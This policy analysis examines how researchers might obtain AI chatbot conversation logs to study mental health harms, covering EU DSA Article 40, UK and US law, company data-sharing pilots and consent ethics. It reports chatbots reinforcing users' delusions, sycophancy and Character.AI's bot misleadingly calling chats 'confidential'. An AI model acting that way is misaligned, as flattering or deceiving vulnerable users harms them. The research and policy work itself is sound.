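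Approval rates alone are a poor measure of access, because an approved researcher can end up with a tool that returns incomplete data. According to figures reported on snurb.info, X rejected about three quarters of applications and TikTok approved about three quarters, yet TikTok still faces a preliminary finding.

The fine makes companies more likely to take Article 40 seriously. It does little about the present delay in access to non-public data, because the applications have mostly been stuck with the regulators, and a company has no duty to answer until it receives a reasoned request.

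### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

The Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine". Vermeulen and Lemoine report that its search function had 159.1 million users in the EU, about three and a half times the threshold for designation. The monthly average had been 120.4 million in October 2025, according to Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026).

The DSA has no category for chatbots, but a chatbot may fit its definition of a search engine: a service that lets people enter queries to search, in principle, all websites, and returns results in any format. Verfassungsblog's article argued that a chatbot which reads web pages and summarises them does the same job as a list of links. The Commission now takes a similar view, describing ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" that retrieves information, including from the web, and combines it into an answer.

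ChatGPT is the first generative AI service to fall under these rules, according to the law firm Slaughter and May (2026). Article 40 therefore gives researchers no right to the logs of other stand-alone chatbots, such as Claude or Character.AI.

OpenAI must now assess its systemic risks every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. It must also reduce them, undergo independent audits, publish a record of the advertisements in ChatGPT and answer requests from vetted researchers. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) explain that a company has four months from designation to comply. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) gives the deadline as the end of December 2026, while Slaughter and May gives it as January 2027.

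### Does the duty cover ordinary conversations?

The 159.1 million people are those who use ChatGPT to search. But ChatGPT often answers without searching the web, and a long conversation about loneliness or a secret discovery may include few searches or none. If Article 40 covers only search, it will be of little use for studying mental health harms.

The case for a narrow reading is that the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, based on how many people search with it, so the duties should apply only to search. The Commission's designation of Snapchat seems to support this reading, because it covered the social network and not the messaging service. If Snapchat's private messages can fall outside a designation, so might private conversations with ChatGPT. Vermeulen and Lemoine, however, cite the Snapchat designation as a sign that the Commission doesn't split services into parts.

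The broad reading rests on Article 34 of the DSA, which requires a company to assess risks from the design, functioning or use of its service and its "related systems, including algorithmic systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest that the chat function may be a related system. Vetted researchers can request data to study the same risks, so if chat belongs in OpenAI's risk assessment, researchers should be able to request chat logs.

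The wording alone somewhat favors the broad reading. The same model writes ChatGPT's answers whether or not it searches, and one conversation can switch between answers with and without search several times. But this reading would apply rules written for search engines to a very large chat service because of one feature, and a court might well resist that.

Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that even if the duty to give access doesn't cover chat, researchers could still examine how OpenAI designs and trains the model, since this affects its search answers. This might give them internal documents about sycophancy, but probably not people's private conversations.

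A regulator might also compromise by releasing only conversations that include a web search. This would serve mental health research poorly. If ChatGPT searched the web in one in ten of a user's conversations, researchers would receive only scattered parts of that person's history and could not tell when a belief first appeared.

OpenAI's European company is in Dublin, so Coimisiún na Meán will presumably make the first decision. OpenAI could not easily use an amendment request to argue that chat is out of scope, because that is not one of the two permitted grounds. Matheson's lawyers note that a company that thinks a researcher is entitled to no data may have to appeal under Irish broadcasting law, within tight time limits. The first reasoned request for chat logs could therefore become a test case.

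### Would a request for crisis conversations pass?

Suppose the law covers ordinary chat, and a university team asks for the logs of EU users whom OpenAI's system flagged for possible suicidal planning or delusions, along with those of a random comparison group. The team would have to show the regulator that its research concerns a systemic risk, that it needs the logs, and that it would protect users' data.

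Systemic risk should be the easiest condition to meet. The DSA's list of risks includes "serious negative consequences to the person's physical and mental well-being", as well as harm to public health and to minors. In the X decision, the Commission named psychology among the relevant fields and accepted small and qualitative studies. It also accepted research on how people use a service, which X had tried to exclude. X is challenging the decision in court. The decision concerned public data, but access to non-public data depends on the same list of risks. The team could strengthen its case by also testing whether OpenAI's safeguards, such as helpline messages, work.

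Necessity is harder to show. Coimisiún na Meán expects applicants to consider public data first, which is no obstacle for this subject. But it could reasonably ask why donated logs or OpenAI's own counts would not be enough. The team could answer that neither provides a representative sample of users' conversations.

Researchers would have to justify each type of data and each month of history they request. A request for 12 months of logs from a few thousand people, with a stated reason for each field, would have a much better chance than a request for every conversation about suicide, which would probably fail.

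Data protection will probably be the hardest condition to meet. These conversations reveal information about people's health, which the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects especially strictly. The team would almost certainly need a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to the people in the data and how to reduce them. In Germany, data protection authorities also help assess applications, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Stronger enforcement of the Digital Services Act through data access* (2025). Weller said applicants must also meet international standards for information security.

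The Dutch team's plan did not meet the security requirements, even though it followed the same standards as the team's successful grant applications. A study of suicidal conversations would need far stronger protection, and a secure research environment is probably the only realistic option. There is little official guidance. The EDPB, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, adopted its guidelines on the DSA and the GDPR in September 2026. They have sections on advertising, recommendations and the protection of minors, but none on researcher access.

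A careful application could meet all three conditions, though the first attempt may well fail. If the team applied in the first week of January 2027 and the regulator kept to its 80 working days, a decision would come in late April. Amendments, mediation or an appeal could then add months.

### What counts as "data"?

An approved team could still have to argue with the company over what data to hand over, because neither the DSA nor the Commission's detailed rules on vetted access define "data". In *Regulating a floating signifier*, Annabell (2026) examined both companies' comments on a draft of those rules and the data catalogues they later had to publish. Booking.com and Amazon wanted "data" to mean only quantitative datasets. X objected to giving researchers raw data, and Meta argued that companies should not have to create data they don't already have.

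Annabell concludes that companies tend to narrow the term to aggregated, anonymised and ready-made datasets, which would give vetted researchers only aggregate access. Coimisiún na Meán, by contrast, holds that researchers may ask for any type of data, including data outside a company's catalogue. The Commission's rules also mention internal documents and the results of A/B tests. OpenAI's test of its sycophantic GPT-4o update would seem to qualify.

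The wider view matters because the catalogues are, in Weller's judgement, superficial so far, and researchers often have to guess what data a company holds. A catalogue should at least list data on the risks the company has identified, so if OpenAI's first risk assessment includes psychosis or suicide, its catalogue should list the related records.

Meta's objection is the most reasonable of the three, since a company can't build a new measuring system for every applicant. But it could hinder research on rare harms, which depends on automated scores to find enough cases. OpenAI may already hold such scores from its 2025 estimates. If researchers wanted scores based on a different definition, OpenAI could object that this would require creating new data. The researchers would then have to request many more conversations and score them themselves, making the request harder to justify as proportionate.

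### The United Kingdom and the United States

Neither country gives researchers a working right to see private chat logs. The table compares their laws and proposals with Article 40.

| Law or proposal | Status | Could researchers get private chat logs? |
|---|---|---|
| EU: DSA, Article 40(12) | In force, and applies to ChatGPT from about January 2027 | No, only public data |
| EU: DSA, Article 40(4) | In force, and applies to ChatGPT from about January 2027 | Possibly, if it covers ordinary chat |
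| UK: Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, section 125 | Parliament has passed the power, but there is no working scheme | Not yet |
| US: Platform Accountability and Transparency Act | A bill in the Senate, with no legal force | No |
| California: companion chatbot law (SB 243) | In force, with annual reports due from July 2027 | No, only counts and descriptions of safeguards |

The British law allows the government to set up a system of researcher access for studying online safety. Boutopoulou writes in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (2026) that the government still has to decide how such a system would be run, funded and designed. She was the lead author of a taskforce report on the subject, published on 9 September 2026.

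In *Final report*, Gardener (2026) summarises the taskforce's three recommended routes: clearer legal guidance on scraping public data, better support for data donation, and an independent body, set up by law, that could approve researchers and manage secure access to company data. Private conversations can't be scraped, but users can donate them. The taskforce hopes people will eventually be able to share their data continuously instead of exporting one file at a time, which would suit studies that follow users for months. Only the independent body could provide a sample that includes people who would never think of donating. However, the taskforce was concerned with social media, so extending its plan to chatbots would take a further decision.

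In the United States, senators from both parties have reintroduced the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act. Earlier versions would have required large social media platforms to share data with researchers with projects approved by the National Science Foundation, a federal research funder. This requirement resembles Article 40(4). However, the bill has not become law, and a bill written for social media might not cover chatbots.

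California's law, enacted in October 2025, applies to companion chatbots. From July 2027, their operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to crisis services, and describe how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. The reports may not contain personal information, and the law gives researchers no access to the underlying records. If a company's referral count doubled, researchers could not tell whether more users were in crisis or the company had become better at detecting crises.

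## What do AI companies share with outsiders now?

OpenAI does not have to answer legal requests for data until about January 2027, and Anthropic has no such duty. For now, researchers depend on what the companies choose to offer, which so far has been counts, summaries, special access for testing, and money. None of the arrangements in the table gave independent researchers the conversations of ordinary users.

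| Arrangement | Who chose the questions | Who handled users' conversations | What outsiders received | Who could publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pilot, 2026 | Three outside research groups | Anthropic | Categories and counts | The groups, after a limited review by Anthropic |
| Transluce's mental health evaluation, 2026 | Transluce, with clinicians | OpenAI and Anthropic | Anonymised information about real use, and special access for testing | Transluce |
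| Study of emotional use, 2025 | OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab | OpenAI, for ordinary users | Published findings | OpenAI and MIT |
| Well-being study, 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic | Published findings | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's grants, 2025 and 2026 | Applicants, within OpenAI's themes | Nobody, as grantees collect their own data | Money | Grantees |

### Anthropic's pilot

In *Grounding AI Policy* (2024), the digital rights group CDT urged AI companies to try larger data-sharing programmes with researchers. Anthropic ran one in spring 2026 and described it that August in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). Three groups took part: the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models.

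Each group designed a study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic ran the studies in Anthropic Insights, the tool its own staff use to analyse Claude conversations. The process went like this:

1. The group writes a fixed set of questions, such as whether the chatbot ever pushes back on the user.
2. The group tests the questions on WildChat, the public collection, where it can read the conversations and check the answers.
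3. Anthropic's legal and privacy staff review the questions.
4. Claude reads a random sample of real conversations and answers every question for each one.
5. The tool counts the answers to multiple-choice and numerical questions. It sorts free-text answers into clusters of similar ones, and Claude writes a short description of each cluster.
6. The tool drops any cluster with too few conversations or users.
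7. Anthropic's staff check the remaining descriptions, remove anything that threatens privacy or explains how to get around safeguards, and send the rest to the group.

None of the groups studied mental health crises. The Oxford lab came closest, with a study of how people feel while they use Claude. In its early results, users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm and to push back when Claude refused or disagreed. Claude's warmth may cheer people up, or it may be a response to their cheerfulness. The Stanford lab found that in over half of the conversations, people handed Claude work that affects others or is hard to undo. METR's preliminary results suggest that newer models save programmers more time.

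The terms were good for the research groups, who could publish findings that embarrassed Anthropic. The company could review their work only for user privacy, information that would help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and accuracy. Anthropic edited or withheld clusters covering about 3–4% of the conversations in each study and told the groups why. It also released the data the groups had received, so anyone can reanalyse them. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed.

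But Anthropic picked groups it already knew, ran the analysis and had the final say over which data to share. It can also decide not to repeat the exercise, just as Meta could after its 2020 election studies.

Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) openly discloses weaknesses in the tool that matter a great deal for mental health research. When asked what the chatbot did wrong, Claude will name a fault in every conversation, even where there was none. Its descriptions also tend to assume the worst. For example, it may label ordinary agreement with a user "uncritical sycophancy".

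Such mistakes are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations behind a result. Anthropic discarded all the answers to one of the Oxford lab's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had misled Claude. Testing questions on WildChat helps only partly, because its conversations are more casual than typical Claude use, and some questions that worked well on it gave misleading results on the real data. Logs donated by people who had been through a delusional spiral would be a better test for questions about delusions.

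In Anthropic's published accuracy check, about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit their cluster, but the check covered only questions about a conversation's topic. A study of delusional spirals also needs judgements about the user's emotional state and the chatbot's behaviour. In Moore and colleagues' study of donated logs, automated labels for one such judgement barely agreed with human labels.

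Anthropic therefore warns that the clusters cannot support strong claims about how common a harm is. To measure that, it recommends fixed categories, with an option for "nothing notable". The advice is sensible, but researchers would still need to know how often Claude puts a conversation in the wrong category.

### Transluce's simulated crises

Transluce, an independent AI research lab, used company data to make simulations more realistic. OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised information about how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about their mental health. Both companies and Google DeepMind also gave it special access to compare their consumer apps with the programming interfaces (APIs) that outside testers normally use.

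Transluce created 157 simulated users with problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and mania, and deliberately made many of them difficult cases. It ran more than 50,000 conversations between these users and 77 variants of models that eight developers released between May 2024 and July 2026. Automated judges scored the conversations for 14 behaviours, which Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts.

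The results, published on 31 August 2026, are mostly encouraging. Newer models almost never endorsed suicide or helped with it. The newest ones reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of the conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Many of the remaining problems arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. It might help with a story about suicide even when the details suggested the user was writing about themselves.

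Transluce could access the oldest models only through APIs, and those models may have behaved differently in the apps where most people used them. The improvement is still probably real, because *DelusionEval* found a similar drop using passages from real logs.

Transluce compared chatbot apps with APIs and found that models were not generally safer in the apps, apart from banners that point users to sources of help. Researchers who have only an API can therefore worry somewhat less that they are missing important safeguards.

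Transluce used the real-use data to write more realistic simulated users and to check its simulators and judges. It also released MHUsage, a dataset that describes how people discuss mental health with ChatGPT and Claude. But the 2–36% range comes from simulated users, many of them chosen to be difficult, so it doesn't measure how often these models reinforce real people's delusions.

Transluce also published a template of its agreements with the three companies and a detailed statement of the conditions it worked under. Other researchers could start from those documents when they negotiate with AI companies, an advantage over the years when researchers bargained privately with social media companies.

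### Studies that the companies ran themselves

The companies' own studies had much better access to real users. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang and colleagues at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab combined log analysis with a randomised trial. The team used automated classifiers to search more than three million ChatGPT conversations for emotional cues and surveyed over 4,000 users. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations.

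For the trial, nearly 1,000 volunteers used ChatGPT over 28 days. The team randomly assigned them to text or one of two voice modes, and to different kinds of conversation. The heaviest users reported more signs of dependence. But participants chose how much to use ChatGPT, so the random assignment doesn't show that heavy use caused the dependence. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial also could not show how they would have felt without it.

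A later trial by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, is more informative on that point. They randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The 14-day group became less lonely than the one-day group (estimated effect −0.10, *p* = 0.03) and spent more time with people. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they started using AI again (−0.16, *p* = 0.02).

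Most participants had used AI mainly for practical tasks, and some asked other people for help while without it. The effect looks small, and participants knew how long they had gone without AI, which may have influenced their answers. Still, this is better evidence about cause than any comparison of people who chose to use AI a lot with people who chose to use it less.

Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), published on 2 December, matched Claude users' survey answers to their usage records. The company surveyed 2,192 users in March 2026 and 624 of them again in September. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* that the time people spent on Claude.ai had almost no association with their life satisfaction, sense of capability, self-knowledge or relationships.

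People who said they used AI deliberately rather than out of habit scored higher on all four measures. The correlations ranged from 0.17 for life satisfaction to 0.36 for self-knowledge, and even the highest means that one measure accounts for only about 13% of the variation in the other. People who feel in control of their lives may also simply give more positive answers to both sets of questions.

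Average scores changed little over the six months, except that people felt slightly less capable. The average score for feeling capable fell by 0.09 points on a five-point scale, and by 0.27 among 18- to 24-year-olds. Increased use of Claude did not explain the fall. Anthropic suggests that the time of year may have contributed, since many young people start a course or a new job in September.

Anthropic acknowledges that the study can't establish cause. It also wrote its own survey questions instead of using validated scales, and only 28% of the first group answered the second survey. These are serious weaknesses. The results also don't necessarily conflict with those of Zhao and colleagues. For example, if sociable people use Claude more at work, a comparison between users could hide a small harmful effect on each user.

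The study provides very little evidence about severe harms. If OpenAI's rate of 0.07% applied to Claude users, only one or two of the 2,192 people would show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week.

### Grants without data

OpenAI also pays outsiders to do research. In December 2025 it announced up to $2 million in *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025). In September 2026 it announced $5 million for research on 13- to 17-year-olds in *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026). Neither call for proposals offers usage data. Applicants for the teen grants had to explain how they would recruit participants and show that they could reach them.

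Matias and Epps (2025), in *Beware of OpenAI's 'Grantwashing' on AI Harms*, accuse the company of paying for research that is bound to fail. They use "grantwashing" to mean spending a small sum on outside studies while withholding the information and resources the studies need. They argue that the results are inconclusive, but the company appears responsible and regulators lose interest.

Matias and Epps compare OpenAI's mental health grants, which were worth $5,000 to $100,000 each, with those of the US National Institute of Mental Health, whose median research project grant in 2024 was $642,918. OpenAI's whole $2 million would have paid for about three grants of that size. The company received more than 1,000 applications and could have funded 20 at the $100,000 maximum.

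The comparison is fair for a clinical study that follows patients over time, but less fair for some of the work OpenAI invited. For example, a small team can cheaply collect slang about mental health that OpenAI's classifiers might miss. The teen programme also addresses much of the complaint about money, because a single grant can reach $1 million.

The complaint about data is stronger, and the teen programme does not address it. Matias and Epps point out that OpenAI is withholding its records of how people use its products, the resource that would help most. A team with $1 million could run a good cohort study with donated logs, but it would still have no representative sample of ChatGPT users.

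OpenAI's panel of internal experts and advisers also chooses who gets the teen grants. One welcome criterion is whether a project can produce trustworthy findings even if they are unfavourable to AI companies. OpenAI requires grantees to send it a final report but only encourages them to publish, so a disappointing result could go unpublished.

Accepting the money may limit researchers' access to people and data. Matias and Epps have found in their own work that bereaved families refuse to talk to scientists funded by the companies they blame. A grant from OpenAI could also complicate an application for its data under Article 40, because vetted researchers must be independent of commercial interests. Matias and Epps would prefer AI companies to commit 3–5% of their research budgets to independent safety science, much as the Human Genome Project set aside money for research on its ethical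 and social effects.

### Reasons for caution, and the people who already read chats

The companies have good reasons to be careful. A leaked conversation about suicide could do lasting harm to the person who wrote it. Preparing data safely also takes a lot of work. Anthropic found its pilot slow and resource-intensive, even though it worked with three groups it trusted and gave them no access to individual conversations. OpenAI also has a less creditable reason, because families suing it could use unfavourable findings in court.

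Strangers already read some private chats. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that very few people at OpenAI have to check millions of users' messages, and that they can't keep up with the disturbing ones. One woman, called Sarah in the article, felt as though she read people's diaries for a living. According to OpenAI's help pages, authorised staff and outside service providers may see conversations for purposes such as investigating abuse.

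This weakens any claim that nobody outside the conversation can ever be allowed to read it. Both this and OpenAI's published estimates of users in crisis suggest that the company can already find many of the conversations researchers would want to study.

Staff access to chats doesn't by itself justify giving researchers access on the same terms. Staff read chats to enforce rules or respond to danger, and a user might accept that but object to research. Each additional reader also increases the chance of a leak. The chats that staff have read wouldn't make a good research sample either, because they are mostly ones that a system or a person flagged as alarming.

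### What counts and summaries can answer

Aggregate access suits questions about large numbers of conversations. In January 2026, for example, Anthropic and researchers from the University of Toronto reported on 1.5 million Claude conversations. According to Tech Digest, about one in 1,300 showed signs of "reality distortion", meaning that the chatbot may have made the user's beliefs less accurate. Anthropic also found that the rate of potentially disempowering conversations, a broader category that includes reality distortion, was rising.

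A count like this can show a trend that no collection of donated logs would, but the count alone isn't enough to tell whether the model changed, the users changed, or people began bringing different problems to it.

Studies of model updates are probably the best use of aggregate access. In the pilot, Anthropic chose a period for METR that included the release of a new Claude model, so METR could compare conversations before and after. Another group could use the same design to test whether a new model endorses false beliefs less often. It could also check whether the user or the chatbot was the first in a conversation to suggest that the user had a special mission.

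Rare harms are harder to study with the tool. At a rate of one in 1,300, about 190 conversations in a sample of 250,000 would show signs of reality distortion. If researchers divided those by model, time of day and topic, many of the groups would be so small that the tool would drop them. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group size substantially, which will protect users better but make rare harms even harder to study.

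Aggregates like these can't show one person getting worse, because the samples contain too little of anyone's history. In Anthropic's 2025 study of emotional conversations, no category averaged more than 1.15 conversations per user. Anthropic cites this as evidence that a few heavy users did not drive the results. But it is a drawback for research on delusional spirals, where researchers need to follow those heavy users.

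The 19 people in Moore and colleagues' study had about 250 conversations each. If a company randomly sampled one conversation in 1,000, the chance of including at least two from any one of these people would be less than 3%. Even with a bigger sample, researchers couldn't link a person's conversations, because the results include no code to show that two conversations came from the same person.

The companies can follow people over time. Anthropic did so in its well-being study, and for its June 2026 Economic Index report it linked survey answers to usage data through a privacy-preserving system (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic tells participants in its AI-led interviews that it may combine their answers with summaries of their Claude use and may share de-identified answers with outside researchers.

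A company could therefore let outsiders design a study that follows consenting users for a year and reports only group results. The study might count how many of the people whose night-time use doubled had worse symptoms three months later. That would be a large improvement on the pilot, and no researcher would need to see an individual's record. But if Claude misclassified a novelist's drafts as delusions, it could repeat the error every month. Researchers who saw only the totals might then report a year-long psychosis.

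## Whose consent does the research need?

Researchers who want to follow users for a year, link their chats to a survey or read their transcripts need either the users' agreement or a good reason to go ahead without it. They could rely on the company's terms of service, if those terms permit research. They could also ask each user to opt in, or notify users and let them opt out. Alternatively, an ethics board, the committee that must approve research on people, could waive the need for consent.

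### What users think happens to their chats

Many people who confide in chatbots misunderstand how private their chats are. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, interviewed 21 American adults who used general chatbots for mental health support at least once a month. Seven thought health privacy rules such as HIPAA protected their chats. HIPAA is a US law that binds healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors, and it doesn't cover most chatbots. One woman had signed confidentiality papers with her therapists and assumed she had agreed to something similar when she accepted ChatGPT's terms. Thirteen of the 21 had never read a privacy policy.

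Thirteen interviewees also worried about their chats reaching employers, insurers or other outsiders. But five said they shared freely partly because they hoped their struggles might improve the technology or help other people. That is encouraging for data donation, though someone glad to improve a chatbot may still not want a psychiatrist to read their messages. The interviewees also came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, so they may be more willing to share than most users.

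About half of them tried to protect themselves, mostly by leaving out or disguising personal details. One woman in her sixties or seventies asked the chatbot to treat her troubles as those of a 65-year-old character in a book. A researcher who read her log without talking to her could easily mistake her distress for fiction.

There is much less evidence on how many users would donate their chats to research. Sehgal and colleagues collected histories from 766 people, but that number doesn't show how many others would refuse. Surveys about hypothetical donation would probably overstate willingness, since respondents can say yes without sharing their chats.

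### Four legal bases

The EU's GDPR prohibits the use of health data unless an exception applies. The two most relevant here are explicit consent and scientific research based on an EU or national law that includes safeguards for the people whose data is used. Researchers also need one of the GDPR's general legal grounds, such as a task in the public interest.

The main US rules for research on people, known as the Common Rule, cover research that federal agencies fund or conduct. Many universities also apply them to other research. The rules usually don't cover a company that studies its own users with its own money.

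| Basis | Test under the GDPR | Test under the Common Rule | Who is likely to be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms of service | Accepting general terms is not explicit consent to research on health data | Accepting general terms is not informed consent | Very few people, mainly those who deleted their chats |
| Specific opt-in, including data donation | Consent must be free, specific, informed and explicit, and as easy to withdraw as to give | Participants must receive the key facts and agree without pressure | People who are still ill, ashamed or distrustful, and those who have died |
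| Opt-out with notice | Silence is not consent, so researchers need the research exception, and users can usually object | Silence is not consent, so the ethics board must also approve a waiver | People who care most about privacy, or whose illness makes them suspicious |
| Approved waiver | An ethics board's approval is not enough, so researchers need the research exception | The study must meet five conditions | Very few people, mainly those who deleted their chats |

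Consent through **terms of service** would give researchers the most complete sample for the least work, but the interviews suggest that users don't know what they have agreed to. Defenders can reply that hardly anybody reads terms and that society benefits from the research. This is a fair argument for counting conversations by topic but a poor one for letting a stranger read about someone's suicide attempt, because most users would be surprised to learn that they had agreed to that.

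**Specific opt-in** respects people's choices best, but it can badly distort the results. Suppose researchers invite 10,000 users, of whom 100 (1%) have had a delusional episode, and 20% of the other users agree to take part. If only 5% of the affected users agree, they will make up 0.25% of the sample. If 40% agree because they want their story heard, they will make up 2%, and the estimated rate will be eight times as high.

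Researchers can check for some of this bias. A company could supply summary figures for all users, such as their ages and hours of use, and researchers could give more weight to volunteers from underrepresented groups. But weighting can't correct for differences that nobody measured, such as shame. The bias matters less in studies of how a spiral develops, so opt-in should be the normal choice for them.

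**Opt-out with notice** keeps more people in the sample, but those with the most to lose may never take in the notice. Similarly, one of Kwesi and colleagues' interviewees said that someone in crisis would not stop to switch on a privacy tool. Companies can reduce the problem by showing the notice several times over a month or more and by keeping a permanent setting where users can change their choice later. Even so, ignoring a notice is weak evidence of agreement, so opt-out suits studies in which few or no people read the chats.

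**A waiver** can bring in people whom an invitation would never reach. Under the Common Rule, an ethics board must find that:

1. The study poses no more than minimal risk, meaning no more than people meet in daily life or in routine examinations.
2. The researchers could not practicably do the study without the waiver.
3. If they use identifiable information, they could not practicably do the study without it in that form.
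4. The waiver will not harm the participants' rights and welfare.
5. The researchers will give participants more information afterwards, where that is appropriate.

Critics can object that studying chats about suicide poses far more than minimal risk, because a leak could do serious harm. But risk also depends on how likely a leak is, and software that counts categories inside a secure system is much less risky than a clinician reading whole transcripts. Critics can also object that a company could ask for consent, since it can message all its users whenever it likes. This objection is harder to answer. Researchers should have to show that asking would ruin the study, for example because the people they most need would be the least likely to reply, and not just that it would add cost or delay.

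A waiver also doesn't override other laws. For example, the US Stored Communications Act limits when some providers may disclose the contents of people's messages, though it is unclear how far the Act applies to chatbots.

### People who were psychotic

Someone diagnosed with psychosis may still be able to consent, because capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. Broadly, the person must understand the relevant facts, weigh them and communicate a choice. Someone with a fixed delusion about their neighbour, for example, may be able to decide about a study.

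Delusions about the chatbot are more of a problem. A man who believes that he and ChatGPT have discovered a new physics may donate his log because he expects scientists to confirm the discovery. He has understood the consent form but not the purpose of the study. Before accepting his log, researchers should ask him to explain in his own words what the researchers will do with it, and wait if his answer depends on the delusion.

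The best time to ask for consent is after recovery, when people can decide what to do with things they wrote while ill. Researchers who accepted consent during an episode should ask again once the person is well, before anyone reads the log. But a study that accepts only recovered people will miss those who stay ill. With the ethics board's approval, a legally authorised representative may be able to consent for some of them, if they don't object.

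A cohort study can avoid much of this difficulty by asking people for consent while they are well. Participants can decide in advance whether researchers should keep collecting their data, pause collection or delete the data if they become ill. Researchers should ask again before any new use, such as linkage to health records, and after any episode that casts doubt on the original consent. Otherwise, a yearly reminder would be enough, and it would lose far fewer people than the monthly renewals in Meta's Instagram pilot.

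Researchers should accept a refusal without testing the person's capacity to decide. If someone withdraws because they believe the researchers are spies, the researchers should still stop. Once the person recovers, the researchers can ask whether they want to rejoin.

### Minors and their parents

Under the Common Rule, research on children normally needs a parent's permission and the child's own agreement, known as assent. Under the GDPR, children can consent to online services using their data once they reach an age that each country sets between 13 and 16, though national rules on research may still require a parent's consent. OpenAI asks applicants for its teen research grants to explain how they will obtain consent and assent, and it requires parental consent "where appropriate".

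Parental permission usually protects a child, but asking for it can cause harm. A 15-year-old may have told a chatbot that they are gay, or that their father hits them. If researchers write only to families of teenagers whom the company's system has flagged, parents can infer from the letter that something is wrong. Researchers should instead invite a broad sample of teenagers, so that parents can't infer anything about their own child from an invitation. The permission form should also state that giving permission doesn't entitle parents to read the chats.

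The Common Rule allows an ethics board to waive parental permission where it would not reasonably protect the child, such as when the child is neglected or abused. The researchers must then provide another safeguard, such as an independent adult who can advise the teenager. This exception should stay narrow, because many parents would want the chance to help. Adam Raine's parents learned of his conversations only after he died. Teenagers who turn 18 during a study should decide for themselves whether to stay in it.

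### People who have died

Neither the GDPR nor the Common Rule protects the dead, so researchers can often legally study the chats of someone who died by suicide without anyone's consent. Some EU countries do have their own rules, and HIPAA protects health records for 50 years after death. Excluding users who died by suicide would remove the worst outcomes from the evidence.

When a user has died, the family has a strong claim to be asked for consent, but they may not know what the user would have wanted. The chats may contain secrets kept from them, or complaints about them. A reasonable rule would be to follow any wish the user recorded, and otherwise to ask whoever handles the estate. Relatives should not gain access to the chats through the study.

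A user's death also doesn't determine what a company does with its copy of their chats. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old user of Character.AI, died by suicide, and his mother sued the company in 2024. They settled in October 2026. Jones (2026) points out in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* that it is still unclear whether the company has kept his chats or trained its models on them.

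### Other people in the chats

A user who writes "my sister Anna has stopped taking her lithium" has revealed Anna's health data, but Anna hasn't consented to anything, and the user can't consent for her. Both the GDPR and the Common Rule can apply to her if researchers could identify her.

When a user writes about her sister, asking the sister for consent is usually worse than not asking, because researchers would have to find her and tell her what the user had written. It is better to remove or alter details about other people before anyone reads the log, and to ban researchers from studying or contacting them. These protections will be imperfect, especially for family members the user mentions every day. A study that focuses on a couple's relationship or a family's conflicts should ask the other people for consent too.

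### Withdrawal and linkage

Participants should be able to leave at any time without giving a reason, but researchers can't take one person out of a published average. Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier analysis unlawful, and researchers may refuse to erase data if erasure would seriously damage the research. In US practice, researchers can generally keep data collected before a participant withdrew.

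Promising more than the law requires would be fairer. Until a stated date, when it fixes its dataset for analysis, the team would delete the whole log on request. After that date, the team would keep its results but delete the log from its working files and not use it in new studies. If a scientific journal requires the team to keep a sealed copy for checking results, the consent form should mention this.

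Researchers need to ask separately for consent to link chats to health records, because many people would share their chats but not their diagnoses, and others would prefer the reverse. In the United States, patients normally give a HIPAA authorisation that specifies which records their provider will release, to whom, for what purpose and until when. People who refuse linkage should still be able to take part in the rest of the study, because accepting only those who agree to everything would needlessly exclude the most cautious users.

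### The sale of Character.AI

The bankruptcy of Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, put millions of people's chats up for sale. The company filed on 12 October 2026 and planned to sell or license most or all of its assets, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

The Character.AI assets proposed for auction included chats from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026). Users discussed self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, sometimes with characters that posed as therapists. The company linked each chat to a profile and an IP address, and gave risk scores to users it flagged. This data is much of what mental health researchers want, and users had been told it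 would not be sold.

The company said in its privacy policy that it did not "sell personal information for monetary consideration", but the policy allowed it to transfer data if the company itself was sold. The chatbot was more reassuring when users asked about privacy. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*, quotes it telling them that it was a "safe, confidential space", which they could reasonably believe.

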